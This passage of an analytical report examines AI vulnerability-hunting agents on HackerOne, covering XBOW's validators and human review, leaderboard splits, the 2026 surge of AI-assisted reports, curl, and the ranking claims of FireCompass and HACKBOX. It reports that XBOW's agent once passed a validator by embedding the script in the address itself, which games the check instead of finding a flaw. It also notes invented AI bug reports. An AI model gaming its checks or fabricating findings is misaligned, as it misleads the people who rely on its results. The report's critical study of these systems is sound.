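Choosing better targets also helps here. If one candidate in 100 were real, about half of the same test's flags would be correct.

The agent must supply a web address as evidence of cross-site scripting. The validator, an ordinary program without AI, opens the address in a browser and checks whether the injected script ran by looking for an agreed message on the target's own site.

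Even this check had gaps at first. The agent once passed it with an address that contained the script itself, so the browser ran the script without exploiting any flaw in the target. Dolan-Gavitt described three such failures and fixed the validators as he found each one. He warned that validators are harder to make reliable when the target's owner does not cooperate, as is normal in bug bounty work.

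The checks available on a bug bounty target vary by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Reliable: a browser shows whether the script ran |
| Open redirect, where a link to a trusted site sends visitors elsewhere | Reliable: a browser shows where the visitor ends up |
| Cache poisoning, where a site stores a faulty page and serves it to others | Reliable: repeated requests show whether the site stored the page |
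| Reading a server's files, running code on it, SQL injection, or making it contact other systems | Possible from indirect signs, with somewhat more false positives |
| Access to another user's data | Difficult without knowing what should be private |
| Business logic flaws, such as a refund process that can be abused | Difficult without knowing what the application is for |

XBOW could confirm flaws better in software it ran on its own machines, because it could plant a secret string where no outsider should be able to read it. If the agent returned the string, the flaw was real. XBOW's researchers also planted strings by hand to look for business logic flaws, and the system bypassed the access rules of Redmine, a project management application. In that case, a person had already decided what the agent should not be able to see. The method works only for flaws that expose information.

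A planted string would not reveal a flaw that lets customers claim a refund twice. Prins told CyberScoop that loopholes in a workflow are very hard for AI to find because it has to understand the application's purpose and the business around it.

Validators therefore influence which flaws a system reports. Of the 174 flaws that XBOW had reported in open-source software by August 2025, just over half were cross-site scripting. The mix on HackerOne may have differed, and XBOW has not published it.

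De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW's false-positive rate was between 0 and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. This range fits the table, but he did not explain how XBOW measured it or whether it applied before or after validation. The title of Dolan-Gavitt's talk includes "zero false positives", a stronger claim than his slides support. In them, he acknowledges more false positives for some checks. He also describes another kind of error, where the system correctly shows that it can read a file but the product allows this by design.

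XBOW also wrote in its June post that validation "sometimes" relied on a language model, the method Dolan-Gavitt advised against. XBOW did not say which findings it checked this way, but the staff review would have mattered more for those findings.

### HackerOne's human review rule

HackerOne's rules barred XBOW from submitting findings without human review. *Welcome, Hackbots* (Prins, February 2025) set conditions for hackbots, HackerOne's word for AI systems that search for security flaws with little human direction. Hackbots must not operate "in a fully autonomous manner—yet", and human experts must "investigate, validate, and confirm all potential vulnerabilities" before submission. The person or company running a hackbot is responsible for its conduct and can collect its bounties.

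HackerOne's current *Code of Conduct* keeps the rule but drops the word "yet". Someone who submits large numbers of unverified reports now gets a final warning, then a 12-month ban, then a permanent one. Lee (2026) explained in *Navigating the AI Wave* that researchers are responsible for the quality of a report even if a tool wrote the first draft.

XBOW said its security team reviewed the findings to comply with this policy. The review work must have grown quickly. Prins quoted XBOW as saying it had submitted 65 reports since September 2024 and that 20 of them (31%) were critical. In the 90 days before the June announcement, XBOW submitted at least 885, or about ten a day, and program owners rated 6% of them critical. A small team can review ten findings a day, but it won't have much time for each if the same people have other work.

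### What the review could have changed

XBOW has not published the number of findings its reviewers rejected, either in its posts from June and August 2025 or in Dolan-Gavitt's slides. The effect of the review depends on what the reviewers did with each finding, and some of the possibilities can be roughly estimated.

**Rejecting false findings.** If de Moor's false positive rate of 0 to 10% describes findings that had already passed a validator, reviewers rejected at most about 118 of 1,178 findings to reach nearly 1,060 submissions. If XBOW had submitted those 118 as well, and programs had closed them all as not applicable, it would have lost 590 points, a little over half of its estimated lead. By this estimate, XBOW could have kept first place without anyone removing the false findings, though HackerOne might have limited its submissions or sanctioned it.

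**Judging scope.** A validator can show that a flaw exists, but not that a program accepts reports of that kind. GitHub's *Raising the bar*, the company's advice to researchers in its bug bounty program, warns that GitHub closes reports in known ineligible categories as not applicable, which can lower a researcher's reputation. XBOW's reviewers evidently missed many ineligible reports, since XBOW said program rules were the reason many of its reports were marked informative. The reviewers may have removed many others before submission.

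A reviewer who confirms a flaw can also improve the report by adding evidence or showing that the flaw does more harm than the system reported. Those changes could get a report accepted that would otherwise be marked informative. XBOW did not say whether its staff edited reports or only approved them. It clearly had people who could have improved them, such as Jurado, whom it describes as one of the world's top bug bounty hunters. This contribution is the hardest to estimate and could have been the largest.

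**Closing weak reports early.** XBOW's staff closed most of the 36 not applicable reports themselves. This saved between 95 and 180 points, too few to matter much for the ranking, but it had a larger effect on Signal. If all 36 had been penalised and only resolved reports had counted in XBOW's favour, its Signal would have been (130 × 7 − 36 × 5) ÷ 166 = 4.4. With more than half closed by staff, it would have been at least 5.6 on the same assumptions.

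### What "autonomous" covers

XBOW responds to doubts about its autonomy by saying that "all findings were fully automated" and that the review was there to satisfy HackerOne. This defence has some merit. HackerOne required a review from everyone who ran a hackbot, so XBOW's review does not show that its system needed one.

"No human input" is still too broad for the whole process. De Moor told CyberScoop that XBOW was "a completely autonomous system", but added that "you need to decide what you point it at". Ellis similarly called its workflow "autonomous within the scope you set for it". In the GlobalProtect case, staff had chosen both the application and the type of flaw to look for. The claim fits the search itself, from the start of a test to a validated finding, and the evidence for that comes from XBOW.

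People also changed the system while it was competing. Waisman wrote that XBOW released each new capability on HackerOne and used the feedback to reduce false positives. De Moor said that when a task took more than 100 attempts, it was a sign that the engineers needed to adjust the model. The reports behind the ranking therefore came from a series of versions, improved partly by using verdicts from the programs' reviewers. As a result, the record can't show how well any one version would have done if the engineers had stopped changing it. Using the verdicts wasn't an unfair advantage, because human researchers also learn from rejected reports.

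Validators reduced the human work per finding. XBOW said in the abstract of Dolan-Gavitt's Black Hat talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (2025), that validators let an agent make any number of attempts without giving people more results to review. In its work on open-source software, XBOW attacked each application 100 times for each type of flaw it sought. It found issues so much faster than it reported them that about 650 were still waiting to be reported, and Dolan-Gavitt joked that the hardest part to automate was tracking down the software's maintainers. A bug bounty platform removes most of that work, because every program has already agreed to receive reports.

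### The cost of running the system

XBOW's bounties did not cover the cost of running the system, though many payouts were still pending when de Moor spoke to CyberScoop. He described the system as "quite compute intensive and not cheap". To control the cost, XBOW limited how long the system could spend on certain tasks. De Moor gave no figures for the bounties or the computing, and his comparison of the two apparently left out the salaries of the engineers and reviewers.

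Part of the loss came from XBOW's choice of targets. Most of its triaged reports went to VDPs, where an accepted report earns points but usually no money. Someone who lives on bounties could not afford to spend months on such programs, but XBOW had investors and other uses for the results. It used the leaderboard as a benchmark and collected records of the system's work to improve its models. If XBOW had had to cover its costs from bounties, it would probably have chosen different targets and might have ranked lower, even with the same ability to find flaws.

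## HackerOne's separate rankings for individuals and businesses

XBOW's rise in mid-2025 drew complaints that a company was competing against individuals. That summer, Prins wrote that HackerOne was responding by working on ways "to split the leaderboards between individuals and companies", much as it already separated bug bounty programs from vulnerability disclosure programs. HackerOne announced the split on August 5, 2025. It called the two groups individual researchers and "AI-powered collectives", names that suggest a division between people and machines.

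Prins gave CyberScoop a different reason for not ranking XBOW among individuals: "it's a company, it's not just one person". He said its use of AI was "not unique", because "lots of hackers have AI in their toolkit", but XBOW also had venture funding and several people working behind it.

HackerOne had split its rankings almost two weeks before Waisman announced on August 18 that XBOW was first worldwide. After the split, anyone claiming first place needed to say whether the ranking covered individuals, companies or both, as well as its country, period and type of program.

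An older version of HackerOne's help page describes a leaderboard filter that offers a choice between individuals and collectives. In March 2026, HackerOne renamed collectives "businesses" to match commercial terms it planned to introduce in July, according to its *March 2026 Changelog* (2026). The filter now has three settings (individuals, businesses and all) and shows individuals by default, so visitors see no companies unless they change the setting. Several AI companies advertised their places on the businesses list in 2026, but a company that ranks first there has outscored only other businesses. Only the "all" setting still compares companies with people, as the ranking that XBOW led in June 2025 did.

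### Who counts as a business

HackerOne's *Researcher Business Accounts* defines a business account as a single account for security research that people carry out "as a company or legal entity". The definition excludes informal groups of collaborators and people who set up a company only to receive their own rewards. HackerOne assigns the business label itself, after researchers identify themselves as a business and supply a legal name and place of registration. The account's owner must also verify their identity every 12 months.

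Each business has one profile, one reputation and one place on the leaderboard. HackerOne forbids businesses from adding their employees' personal accounts to a report as collaborators. Without that rule, ten employees could each collect the full 7 points for one accepted report, for a total of 70.

None of these rules mentions how much of the work AI does. HackerOne has no separate registration for AI agents, and it advises a group with a shared identity and a legal entity to use a business account. The table applies the definition to some typical cases.

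| Who is behind the account | What AI does | Ranked as |
|---|---|---|
| A person who tests by hand | Nothing | Individual |
| A person who runs an AI agent overnight and checks its findings | Most of the search | Individual |
| The same person, with a company that only receives the bounties | Most of the search | Individual |
| Three friends who share their reports | Anything | Three individuals |
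| A consultancy whose staff test by hand under one account | Nothing | Business |
| A company like XBOW | Most of the search | Business |

The split therefore makes the rankings fairer to individuals, because HackerOne no longer ranks them against companies by default. XBOW could pay engineers to build its targeting software and run its system at a loss, which few individuals could do for long.

HackerOne's separate rankings for individuals and businesses don't separate AI from humans. HackerOne says that the business label makes "AI-enabled or organization-backed participation more visible", but the label covers AI only when a company runs it, and companies that use no AI get the same label. The rankings also don't adjust for resources, so a firm of two competes with a firm of two hundred, and an individual with a large computing budget competes with one who has a laptop.

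The label also depends on companies identifying themselves as companies. If a founder submits the company's findings from a personal account, the leaderboard will list that account as an individual until HackerOne finds out.

### The tools of human competitors

One reply to the complaints about XBOW is that its human rivals also had help. They write scripts, use AI and share reports with each other. According to The Star, Prins told Bloomberg in June 2025 that security researchers had long automated parts of their work and that nearly all human hackers now used AI to assist with it.

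HackerOne's surveys give somewhat lower figures. In 2024, 20% of more than 2,000 researchers called AI an essential part of their work, up from 14% a year earlier, according to Prins. HackerOne reported that 70% of respondents to the following year's survey said they used AI tools. The difference between 20% and 70% does not measure a one-year rise, because researchers can use AI without considering it essential. The 70% figure does show that many of XBOW's competitors in 2025 had AI tools of their own.

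In the HackerOne post that announced the plan for separate rankings, Prins told researchers to "incorporate AI into your workflow" and recommended, among other tools, a free framework called CAI for building their own hackbots. Some bug bounty programs also openly accept AI tools. GitHub tells researchers that it has "no problem" with the tools as long as researchers validate the output.

The reply is right about the use of AI, which Prins conceded was "not unique", but it is less convincing as a defence of ranking a company among individuals. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an error message still has to pick the targets, do the testing and pay the bills alone. A person who runs a dozen agents on rented computers works much more like XBOW than like the chatbot user, yet both people appear in the same list.

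Separating accounts by light and heavy use of AI would capture this difference better, but HackerOne would have trouble enforcing it. HackerOne can check whether a company exists, but it would have to take a researcher's word for how much of a finding came from a machine. Its rule that a human must confirm every hackbot finding also means no account is supposed to be fully automated. Dividing accounts by legal status is a sensible way to run a competition, but it doesn't show whether a machine can match a person, which was XBOW's original question.

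The same difficulty affects a claim HackerOne made when it introduced the split. Prins said "individual researchers" still found most of the high-impact flaws, but he gave no counts. Even with counts, the comparison would be between companies and people, and some of the people's best finds may have come from their AI tools.

### The surge of AI-assisted reports in 2026

The mix of competitors then changed quickly. Lee, HackerOne's vice president of operations, wrote in May 2026 that more advanced AI models and tools released in February had more than doubled the number of reports across the industry. In a November update, he called January 2026 the "human-only submission era" and said AI-driven volume began in February.

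"Human-only" can't be literally true, because XBOW alone had submitted about 1,000 AI-generated findings by the previous June, and HackerOne's survey had found that AI tools were widely used. February is better understood as the month when AI began to drive the total.

According to Lee, HackerOne received more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than in any earlier quarter, 130% more than a year before and 22% more than in the second quarter. Volume in the second quarter was already about 89% higher than in the third quarter of 2025. October's volume was just below September's peak, and Lee expected further growth.

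These figures count submitted reports, and Lee did not say how many were accepted. He wrote that the signal-to-noise ratio was improving but did not give it. In October, HackerOne moved about 2.4 times as many reports through triage as a year earlier, but that increase could come from rejected reports as well as accepted ones.

Public programs received more of the extra reports than private ones, because anyone with a tool can submit to a public program. Programs with open-source code in scope had the highest submission rates, and more duplicates, since several researchers were pointing AI scanners at the same code. When many people run similar tools, most of the points go to whoever reports a flaw first, so points depend more on speed and less on the ability to find the flaw.

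HackerOne's countermeasures also affect who can compete and how they score:

- **Signal requirements.** From April, HackerOne helped programs set a minimum Signal for submitting reports. Some programs had already gone further. Node.js stopped accepting HackerOne reports from new researchers without a Signal on February 19, as Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) records, where it had previously allowed them a few. A newcomer must now build a record elsewhere.
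- **Identity verification.** Between July and September, HackerOne began to require proof of identity before anyone could submit to a bug bounty program. VDPs remain open to all, so the bounty and VDP rankings now have different conditions of entry.
- **Automated closing.** HackerOne's own AI agents close clear cases of spam, duplicate, informative and not applicable reports, and Lee said that they process close to 50% of all volume.

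If the agents handle about half of 230, human analysts still handle about 115, more than the entire volume a year earlier. Lee said the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler verdicts, but he published no error rates. A researcher could lose points over a wrong verdict, although commenting on an automatically closed report sends it to a person for review.

HackerOne also sorts incoming reports partly by the researcher's record. Lee wrote that its historical data help to distinguish a trusted researcher from "a newly created account backed solely by automated tooling". The company's leaderboard does not show this distinction between people and machines.

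Rules against spam can also drive away good researchers. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, built a mathematical model of this effect. An expert in the model joins a program only if the expected payoff covers the cost of taking part, such as the time needed to prove a flaw or a deposit that the platform may keep. The number of experts, n, settles where

expected payoff with n experts = cost of taking part

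The payoff falls as n grows because more people compete for the same bounties. When a platform raises the cost, experts leave until the payoff for the rest is high enough again. In the paper's main example, the number of experts falls from about 26 to 9. Each remaining expert searches harder, but together they search less than the larger group did.

The figures depend on values that Oyama and colleagues chose, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. The effect may also be weaker on HackerOne, because the model describes burdens on established experts, while Signal requirements mainly keep out newcomers. But when experts do leave, everyone below them on the leaderboard moves up without having become better at finding flaws.

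### What happened at curl

The experience of curl, a free data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, shows how much AI-assisted reports can differ. From 2019, curl's bounty program on HackerOne paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. Over 15% of reports used to be real, but the share fell below 5% in 2025. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, described the change in a series of blog posts that includes *The pressure*. He blamed invented AI findings, weaker reports from humans and people who exaggerated what they found. The project ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, and moved its security reports to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne on March 1 without the rewards.

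Within weeks the reports were much better. By April the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, with about twice as many reports as in 2025, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). These figures imply more than six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities per month as in 2025. The end of the bounty may have discouraged some people from submitting nonsense for money. But according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributed the improvement mainly to better tools, because maintainers of many other projects, including some that don't use HackerOne, saw it too.

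Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports were "practically gone" by October, and that all of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. This means that curl, at least, no longer had a group of reporters working without AI.

The reports were accurate, but the flaws were mostly minor. Stenberg wrote in the spring that every vulnerability found in curl over the past few years had been of low or medium severity, and that the last high-severity one dated from October 2023. The AI tools often came up with odd combinations of settings that nobody was likely to use. Even so, checking the reports and fixing the flaws nearly exhausted curl's maintainers.

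The curl project therefore changed its rules again. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked researchers to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub. It marks any sent through HackerOne as informative and closes them (Stenberg, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, 2026), so even real flaws of these severities no longer earn points. More than 90% of past submissions fell below high severity.

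### First place in 2025 and first place in 2026

A quarterly rank depends on who else is competing, and the competitors on HackerOne have changed a great deal since XBOW ranked first. Suppose an account earns 3,000 points in the second quarter of 2025 and ranks first because its nearest rival earns 2,400. If it earns 3,000 again in the third quarter of 2026, but ten others with newer tools earn more, it ranks eleventh with the same results.

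The surge may have made first place harder or easier to reach. Better tools help rivals find more valid flaws, which raises the score needed to win, while duplicates, stricter rules and departing experts lower it. HackerOne's 2026 figures don't show which effect is larger because they count reports, not leaderboard points.

A first place from 2026 also supports a different conclusion than one from 2025. In spring 2025, XBOW outscored people who had scripts and AI assistants, when only a handful of companies were building similar systems. Topping the combined ranking now means beating people and companies with much stronger models, often the same ones the winner uses. When competitors can all rent the same model, differences in rank are more likely to come from the software built around it, the choice of targets, the money spent on computing and the speed of reporting.

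The individuals' ranking isn't the missing measure of unaided human skill, because its leader in 2026 probably uses AI, perhaps heavily. Matching that leader may be harder for a company than matching an unaided expert. Rankings from before 2023 are better evidence of what people could do without language models, but those people tested other applications, partly under older scoring rules, and had less competition for the easy flaws.

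## FireCompass's third place with 19 accepted reports

In spring 2026, FireCompass, which sells AI agents for penetration testing, entered its agents on HackerOne to see how high they could rank on a small budget. The company reported on its blog that they had reached third place on a US ranking, and that programs had accepted 19 of the quarter's 150 reports (FireCompass, 2026). A year earlier, XBOW had 433 accepted reports when it announced its first-place ranking.

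### The system and its budget

Some of FireCompass's agents map a program's websites and interfaces, some try to exploit flaws in them, and others must prove that a flaw is real. The agents use several large language models, plus smaller ones that FireCompass trained for narrow, frequent decisions. Fixed rules stop the agents from contacting sites outside a program's scope and, by default, from changing a target's data. FireCompass accepts that these controls reduce the number of findings.

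A person then checked every finding before submission, as HackerOne requires. The results therefore reflect the work of both the agents and the reviewers, and FireCompass did not publish how many findings its reviewers rejected.

The whole operation cost about $5,000 a month, but FireCompass has given two accounts of what that sum covers. Its blog calls it a "compute budget", while its press release, FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026), says it also covers human oversight. EC-Council (2026), a training company that has invested in FireCompass, repeats the press release's version.

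The difference matters because FireCompass also says that $5,000 a month is less than a junior penetration tester earns. If it had paid one full-time reviewer a junior tester's salary, it would have had nothing left for computing. Either it spent much less than that on reviewers, or the $5,000 doesn't include their pay.

At $15,000 for the quarter, each accepted report cost about $790, not counting the cost of developing the system. FireCompass did not say how much it received in bounties.

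### How one set of reports gives 12.7% and 51.3%

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 58 | 38.7% |
| Informative | 49 | 32.7% |
| Triaged | 13 | 8.7% |
| Resolved | 6 | 4.0% |
| Not applicable | 6 | 4.0% |
| Still open | 18 | 12.0% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

FireCompass calculates two success rates from these outcomes:

- accepted: (13 + 6) ÷ 150 = 12.7%
- "genuine": (13 + 6 + 58) ÷ 150 = 51.3%

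The second rate counts every duplicate as a real flaw. Both rates include the 18 open reports in the total, and excluding those reports raises the rates to 14.4% and 58.3%. The same calculations for XBOW's 2025 reports gave 48.9% and 72%, so FireCompass comes much closer to XBOW if duplicates count as successes.

The 49 informative reports count against FireCompass's conclusion that "speed, not skill, was the limit" on its rank. They outnumber the accepted reports by more than two to one, and filing them sooner would not have helped, because the programs saw nothing in them that they needed to fix. They had also passed a human check for scope. FireCompass did poorly at judging which accurate findings a program would act on.

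It did better at avoiding false reports. Programs closed only six of the 150 reports as not applicable, although some of the duplicates may have repeated other people's invalid reports.

### How serious the findings were

FireCompass says 64.4% of its findings were high or critical severity. That percentage is based only on the 101 reports with a severity rating, of which 14 were critical, 51 high and 36 medium. The 65 high and critical reports make up 43% of all 150 reports.

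The company's July figures suggest that the lower share is closer to the truth. By July 17 it had filed 37 more reports, all rated, and 17 of them (46%) were high or critical. The sample is small, and FireCompass did not say who assigned the ratings.

Programs accepted 19 reports in all, so at least 46 of the 65 high and critical reports went unaccepted because they were duplicates, still open, or closed for some other reason. FireCompass lists examples of serious flaws, including ones that let an outsider run commands on a server or obtain working login credentials, but it does not say which of these the programs accepted.

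The types of flaw are more impressive than the acceptance rate. Broken access control, where an application lets someone see or change another user's data, is the largest group in FireCompass's breakdown, with 48 of 161 entries. XBOW had found such flaws difficult to confirm automatically in 2025. Business logic flaws were still rare, with six entries. The breakdown does not separate accepted reports from the rest, so it mainly shows what the agents looked for and thought they had found.

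### The board behind "Top 3"

FireCompass claims a place in "HackerOne's Top 3" in the headline of its press release and in "the world's top three" on its blog. According to the blog, the company filtered the leaderboard for the United States, business accounts and web applications, and recorded its places on July 17, 2026. FireCompass describes them as "point-in-time peaks".

| Place | Ranking | Period |
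|---|---|---|
| Third | US country ranking | April to June |
| First | Flaws in the category OWASP A01 | April to June |
| Second | Points from high and critical flaws | July 1 to 17 |
| First | Newcomers | July 1 to 17 |

The OWASP ranking appears only in the press release, which doesn't list the filters used for it. OWASP is a nonprofit that publishes a standard list of web security risks.

FireCompass placed third in a HackerOne ranking filtered for businesses. The filter left out individual researchers, so the placement doesn't show how the system compares with any of them. FireCompass writes that its agents competed against human researchers, which is true in the sense that they were competing with people to report flaws first.

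This weakens the claim by Bikash Barai, FireCompass's founder, that attackers with a small budget "can be as powerful as the world's top hackers". Bruce Schneier, a security expert who advises the company, made the more modest claim in the same press release that AI can find real vulnerabilities cheaply. Nineteen accepted reports for about $15,000 are reasonable evidence for that, regardless of FireCompass's rank.

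Other descriptions of the result vary. EC-Council wrote more precisely of the "top three U.S. business researchers", but left out the restriction to web applications. Business Standard's *FireCompass AI Agent Reaches Top 3 on HackerOne*, a press release, described the same places as positions on "global leaderboards". On a page about its benchmark results, FireCompass gives its rank for April to June as second, without naming the board, and cites the rank as "independent HackerOne validation". Second and third could both be correct for different boards or dates. HackerOne validated individual reports, but the company's own press release notes that HackerOne has not verified or endorsed the claim about the rank.

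Neither FireCompass nor HackerOne states how many accounts were on the filtered board. Third place would mean much more among two hundred companies than among five. A copy of the full list saved that day would show the number. Anysite sells leaderboard data that includes each account's rank and reputation for a chosen quarter and account type, which would also show how far FireCompass was behind the two companies above it.

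### Choosing among boards, filters and dates

A company that wants to advertise a high place has many rankings to search. Leaving aside the lists for types of asset, and counting the views for bug bounty programs, VDPs and both separately, HackerOne offers a US company this many:

| List | Program views | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Total reputation | 3 | 3 |
| High and critical flaws | 2 | 2 |
| Eight categories of flaw | 3 each | 24 |
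| United States | 3 | 3 |
| Newcomers | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 35 |

It can view each of these for businesses alone or for businesses and individuals together, which makes 70 rankings. It can also choose between the last quarter and the current one, which makes 140. Filters for asset types add more, and the order can change every day.

The more rankings a company searches, the more likely it is to do well in one by luck. Suppose 20 equally skilled companies compete, and chance alone decides the order. Any one of them has a 3 in 20, or 15%, chance of a top-three place on a given board. If it can check ten unrelated boards, its chance of finding at least one such place is

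1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80%

One accepted report can count on several HackerOne boards, so the boards are related. The true chance for ten boards is therefore between 15% and 80%, and it rises as the company checks more boards and dates. FireCompass did not say how many combinations of board and date it looked at or where it ranked on the others.

The date of a ranking can improve an account's place as much as the filter can. On July 17, the third quarter was 17 days old, so everyone had recently restarted from zero and a few early verdicts could lift an account to near the top. Two of FireCompass's four places come from those 17 days.

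The newcomer ranking is even narrower. It has a 90-day limit, so with FireCompass's filters it included only American businesses that had sent HackerOne their first valid report since about April 18 and had earned points for web applications. FireCompass may have had only a few rivals there.

This does not mean that FireCompass misreported its places. It published the filters and the date, which many companies would not have done. A company can avoid the selection problem by naming its board and date before the competition starts, or by reporting its place on the same board every quarter.

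### How many points 19 reports can earn

FireCompass did not publish its reputation for the quarter, but HackerOne's scoring rules give each accepted report between 7 and 57 points, which limits the possible total.

| | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 19 accepted reports | 133 | 1,083 |
| 58 duplicates | −290 | 116 |
| 6 not applicable reports | −30 | 0 |
| Total | −187 | 1,199 |

Both extremes are unlikely. The lowest total requires every duplicate to carry a penalty, and the highest requires every accepted report to earn an exceptional bounty. If each accepted report had earned a bounty worth 17 points, XBOW's apparent average in 2025, each would have brought in 24 points in total, and all 19 would have brought in 456.

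Every American business in fourth place or below therefore earned at most about 1,200 points from web applications that quarter, and probably no more than a few hundred. XBOW's accepted reports in mid-2025 were worth 3,031 points before bounties. An individual with nine accepted reports and nine top bounties would have earned 513 points, enough to pass FireCompass if its total was near 456.

The competition for third place was evidently weak. HackerOne may have had few American businesses, many may have submitted little that quarter, or some may have earned most of their points from other types of asset. A rank does not show the gap in points, so the top two companies may have been far ahead of FireCompass.

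### What a duplicate shows

FireCompass describes all 58 duplicates as "real, valid vulnerabilities that another researcher filed first". HackerOne defines duplicates more broadly, so the 58 could include any of the kinds below.

| What the report duplicated | Was there a real flaw to fix? | Would filing a few hours sooner have earned credit? |
|---|---|---|
| A valid report that arrived while the finding waited for review | Yes | Yes |
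| A valid report that arrived before the agents found the flaw | Yes | No |
| An issue the organization's staff already knew about | Usually | Probably not |
| Another of FireCompass's own reports | Yes, but already counted | No |
| An informative report | No | No |
| A not applicable report | No | No |

FireCompass's explanation fits only the first row. Its figure of 51.3% treats all 58 reports as if they belonged in the first two.

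Apart from duplicates, programs had judged 74 of FireCompass's reports and accepted 19, or 26%. If the original reports were accepted at the same rate, about 15 of the 58 duplicates would match a valid report, and the "genuine" share of all 150 would be 34 ÷ 150 = 23%. This estimate is probably too low. A reviewer can close an ineligible report as informative without looking for an earlier copy, so real flaws are likely to be more common among duplicates than among other reports. The true share could be anywhere from 12.7%, if none of the duplicates match a valid report, to 51.3%, if all of them do.

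FireCompass could narrow that range using the detailed points log that HackerOne gives researchers. A duplicate earns 2 points only if it matches a valid report that was still unfixed and unpublished, so counting the duplicates that earned 2 points would give a minimum for how many described real flaws. FireCompass made this distinction in a post about abandoned web addresses that an outsider could take over. It counted four of nine candidate findings as genuine because programs had accepted them or marked them as duplicates of a valid report.

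A duplicate of a valid report is evidence of skill, because the agents found a flaw in a live application without knowing it was there. A leaderboard gives them almost no credit for this. But at least one other competitor had found the same flaw, so even many duplicates don't show that a system can find flaws that others miss, which is what distinguishes the best researchers.

The competitor may also have been another AI system, since FireCompass did not say who filed the original reports. Matching another company's agent would be little evidence of how the system compares with people.

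AI systems with human reviewers don't always have such a high duplicate rate. Shinobi (2026), another company on the businesses list, also checked its findings by hand and reported that about 20% of its submissions were duplicates, roughly half of FireCompass's share.

### Whether faster filing would have helped

FireCompass blames its duplicates on its decision to pay for one review shift a day instead of three. While its findings awaited review, competitors reported the same flaws "minutes or hours" before it did. The company says more reviewers would have turned a meaningful share of the duplicates into credited findings.

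The explanation is plausible for newly listed targets. FireCompass tested new assets first because it expected fewer duplicates there, but other researchers also rush to test them. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2019* (2019) found that in 77% of new programs, someone reported the first valid flaw within 24 hours. If a finding in such a program is held overnight, another researcher can easily report it first and get the credit.

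On older targets, a wait of a few hours should matter much less. Suppose competitors find a given flaw at random moments, once every T hours on average. If a finding waits d hours for review, the chance that someone else reports it during the wait is

1 − e^(−d/T)

During a 12-hour wait for review, the chance that a competitor finds the same flaw is 63% if competitors find it every 12 hours on average, 7% if they find it once a week, and less than 1% if they find it every two months. Slow review is therefore a serious risk only for flaws that competitors find often.

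Duplicates made up 58 of FireCompass's 77 "genuine" findings, or 75%. For 12-hour waits alone to produce that share, competitors would have to find each flaw every eight or nine hours on average. If the waits did cause most of the duplicates, then competitors would soon have found most of the flaws anyway. FireCompass presents speed and skill as alternative explanations, but a system that found less obvious flaws would have needed speed less.

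The number of reports also raises doubts about how long the queue was. FireCompass filed 150 reports in 91 days, fewer than two a day. One shift should be able to handle that many, unless the reviewers were also rejecting many findings. In that case, much of the delay would come from the quality of the agents' findings.

Working out how much credit FireCompass lost to the delay would require knowing, for each duplicate, when the agents confirmed the flaw, when FireCompass filed its report, and when the original report arrived. If the original arrived after the agents confirmed the flaw but before FireCompass filed, FireCompass lost the credit because it waited for review. If the original arrived before the agents confirmed the flaw, extra reviewers would have made no difference, though a faster search might have. It would also be necessary to know whether the original was valid, because an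 invalid report doesn't take credit away from a later one.

FireCompass should already have two of the three times, since it logs every action its agents take and tracks every report. Whether it has the third depends on the program. According to HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports*, a program can give the second researcher access to the original report, including its activity, or just tell them its number. FireCompass may therefore know the third time for only some of the 58, but even 20 would be informative if the reports that programs shared were not mainly of one kind.

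FireCompass could get a clearer answer by sending a random half of its findings to a reviewer immediately and leaving the rest for the daily shift. If the first half produced far fewer duplicates, slow review would be the cause. If the two halves had similar shares of duplicates, the agents were mostly finding flaws that someone had already reported.

FireCompass gives buyers of security testing tools sound advice: ask how many of a tool's findings were real, and "do not judge it on a leaderboard rank alone". The advice comes near the end of a blog post that opens with the company's three best rankings.

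## First places claimed by HACKBOX.AI and Shinobi

FireCompass published its filters, dates and outcomes, so readers can see how little its third place required. HACKBOX, which sells automated penetration testing, gave almost none of this information when it claimed first place six months earlier. The company announced in a press release of January 14, 2026, *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), that its product HACKBOX.AI, a newcomer to HackerOne, had come first in the platform's "monthly overall rankings for the fourth quarter of 2025".

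### What HACKBOX published

| What a reader needs to check the claim | What HACKBOX stated |
|---|---|
| Name of the HackerOne account | Nothing |
| Ranking | "Overall" |
| Period | "Monthly", for a quarter |
| Individuals, companies or both | Nothing |
| Bug bounty programs, VDPs or both | Nothing |
| Number of reports | Nothing |
| Outcomes of the reports | Nothing |
| Work done by people | Nothing |

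The period makes little sense, because a quarter has three months and HackerOne's leaderboard offers views by quarter, by year and for all time. HACKBOX may have meant the 90-day leaderboard, since it wrote that the ranking accounts for report quality. The 90-day formula does this through Signal and Impact, but the main ranking by total reputation does not. Alternatively, HACKBOX may have led some other list for part of the quarter.

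Five days later, HACKBOX (2026) reissued the announcement from Singapore with a new headline, nearly the same text and no further evidence. By March, HACKBOX had changed the claim. *Free Online Penetration Testing Platform*, its press release for a free scanning service, called HACKBOX.AI "the top platform in its category" in HackerOne's global rankings. HackerOne ranks accounts on its leaderboards, and none of the lists it describes is for security products.

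The original claim could still be true, and anyone who knew the account's name could look for it in Anysite's leaderboard data for that quarter. But without the report counts, even a confirmed first place would be weak evidence of skill. HACKBOX cited unnamed analysts who were waiting to see whether AI tools could find complex logical flaws and control false positives. A table of outcomes would have helped to answer both questions.

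### How Shinobi worked

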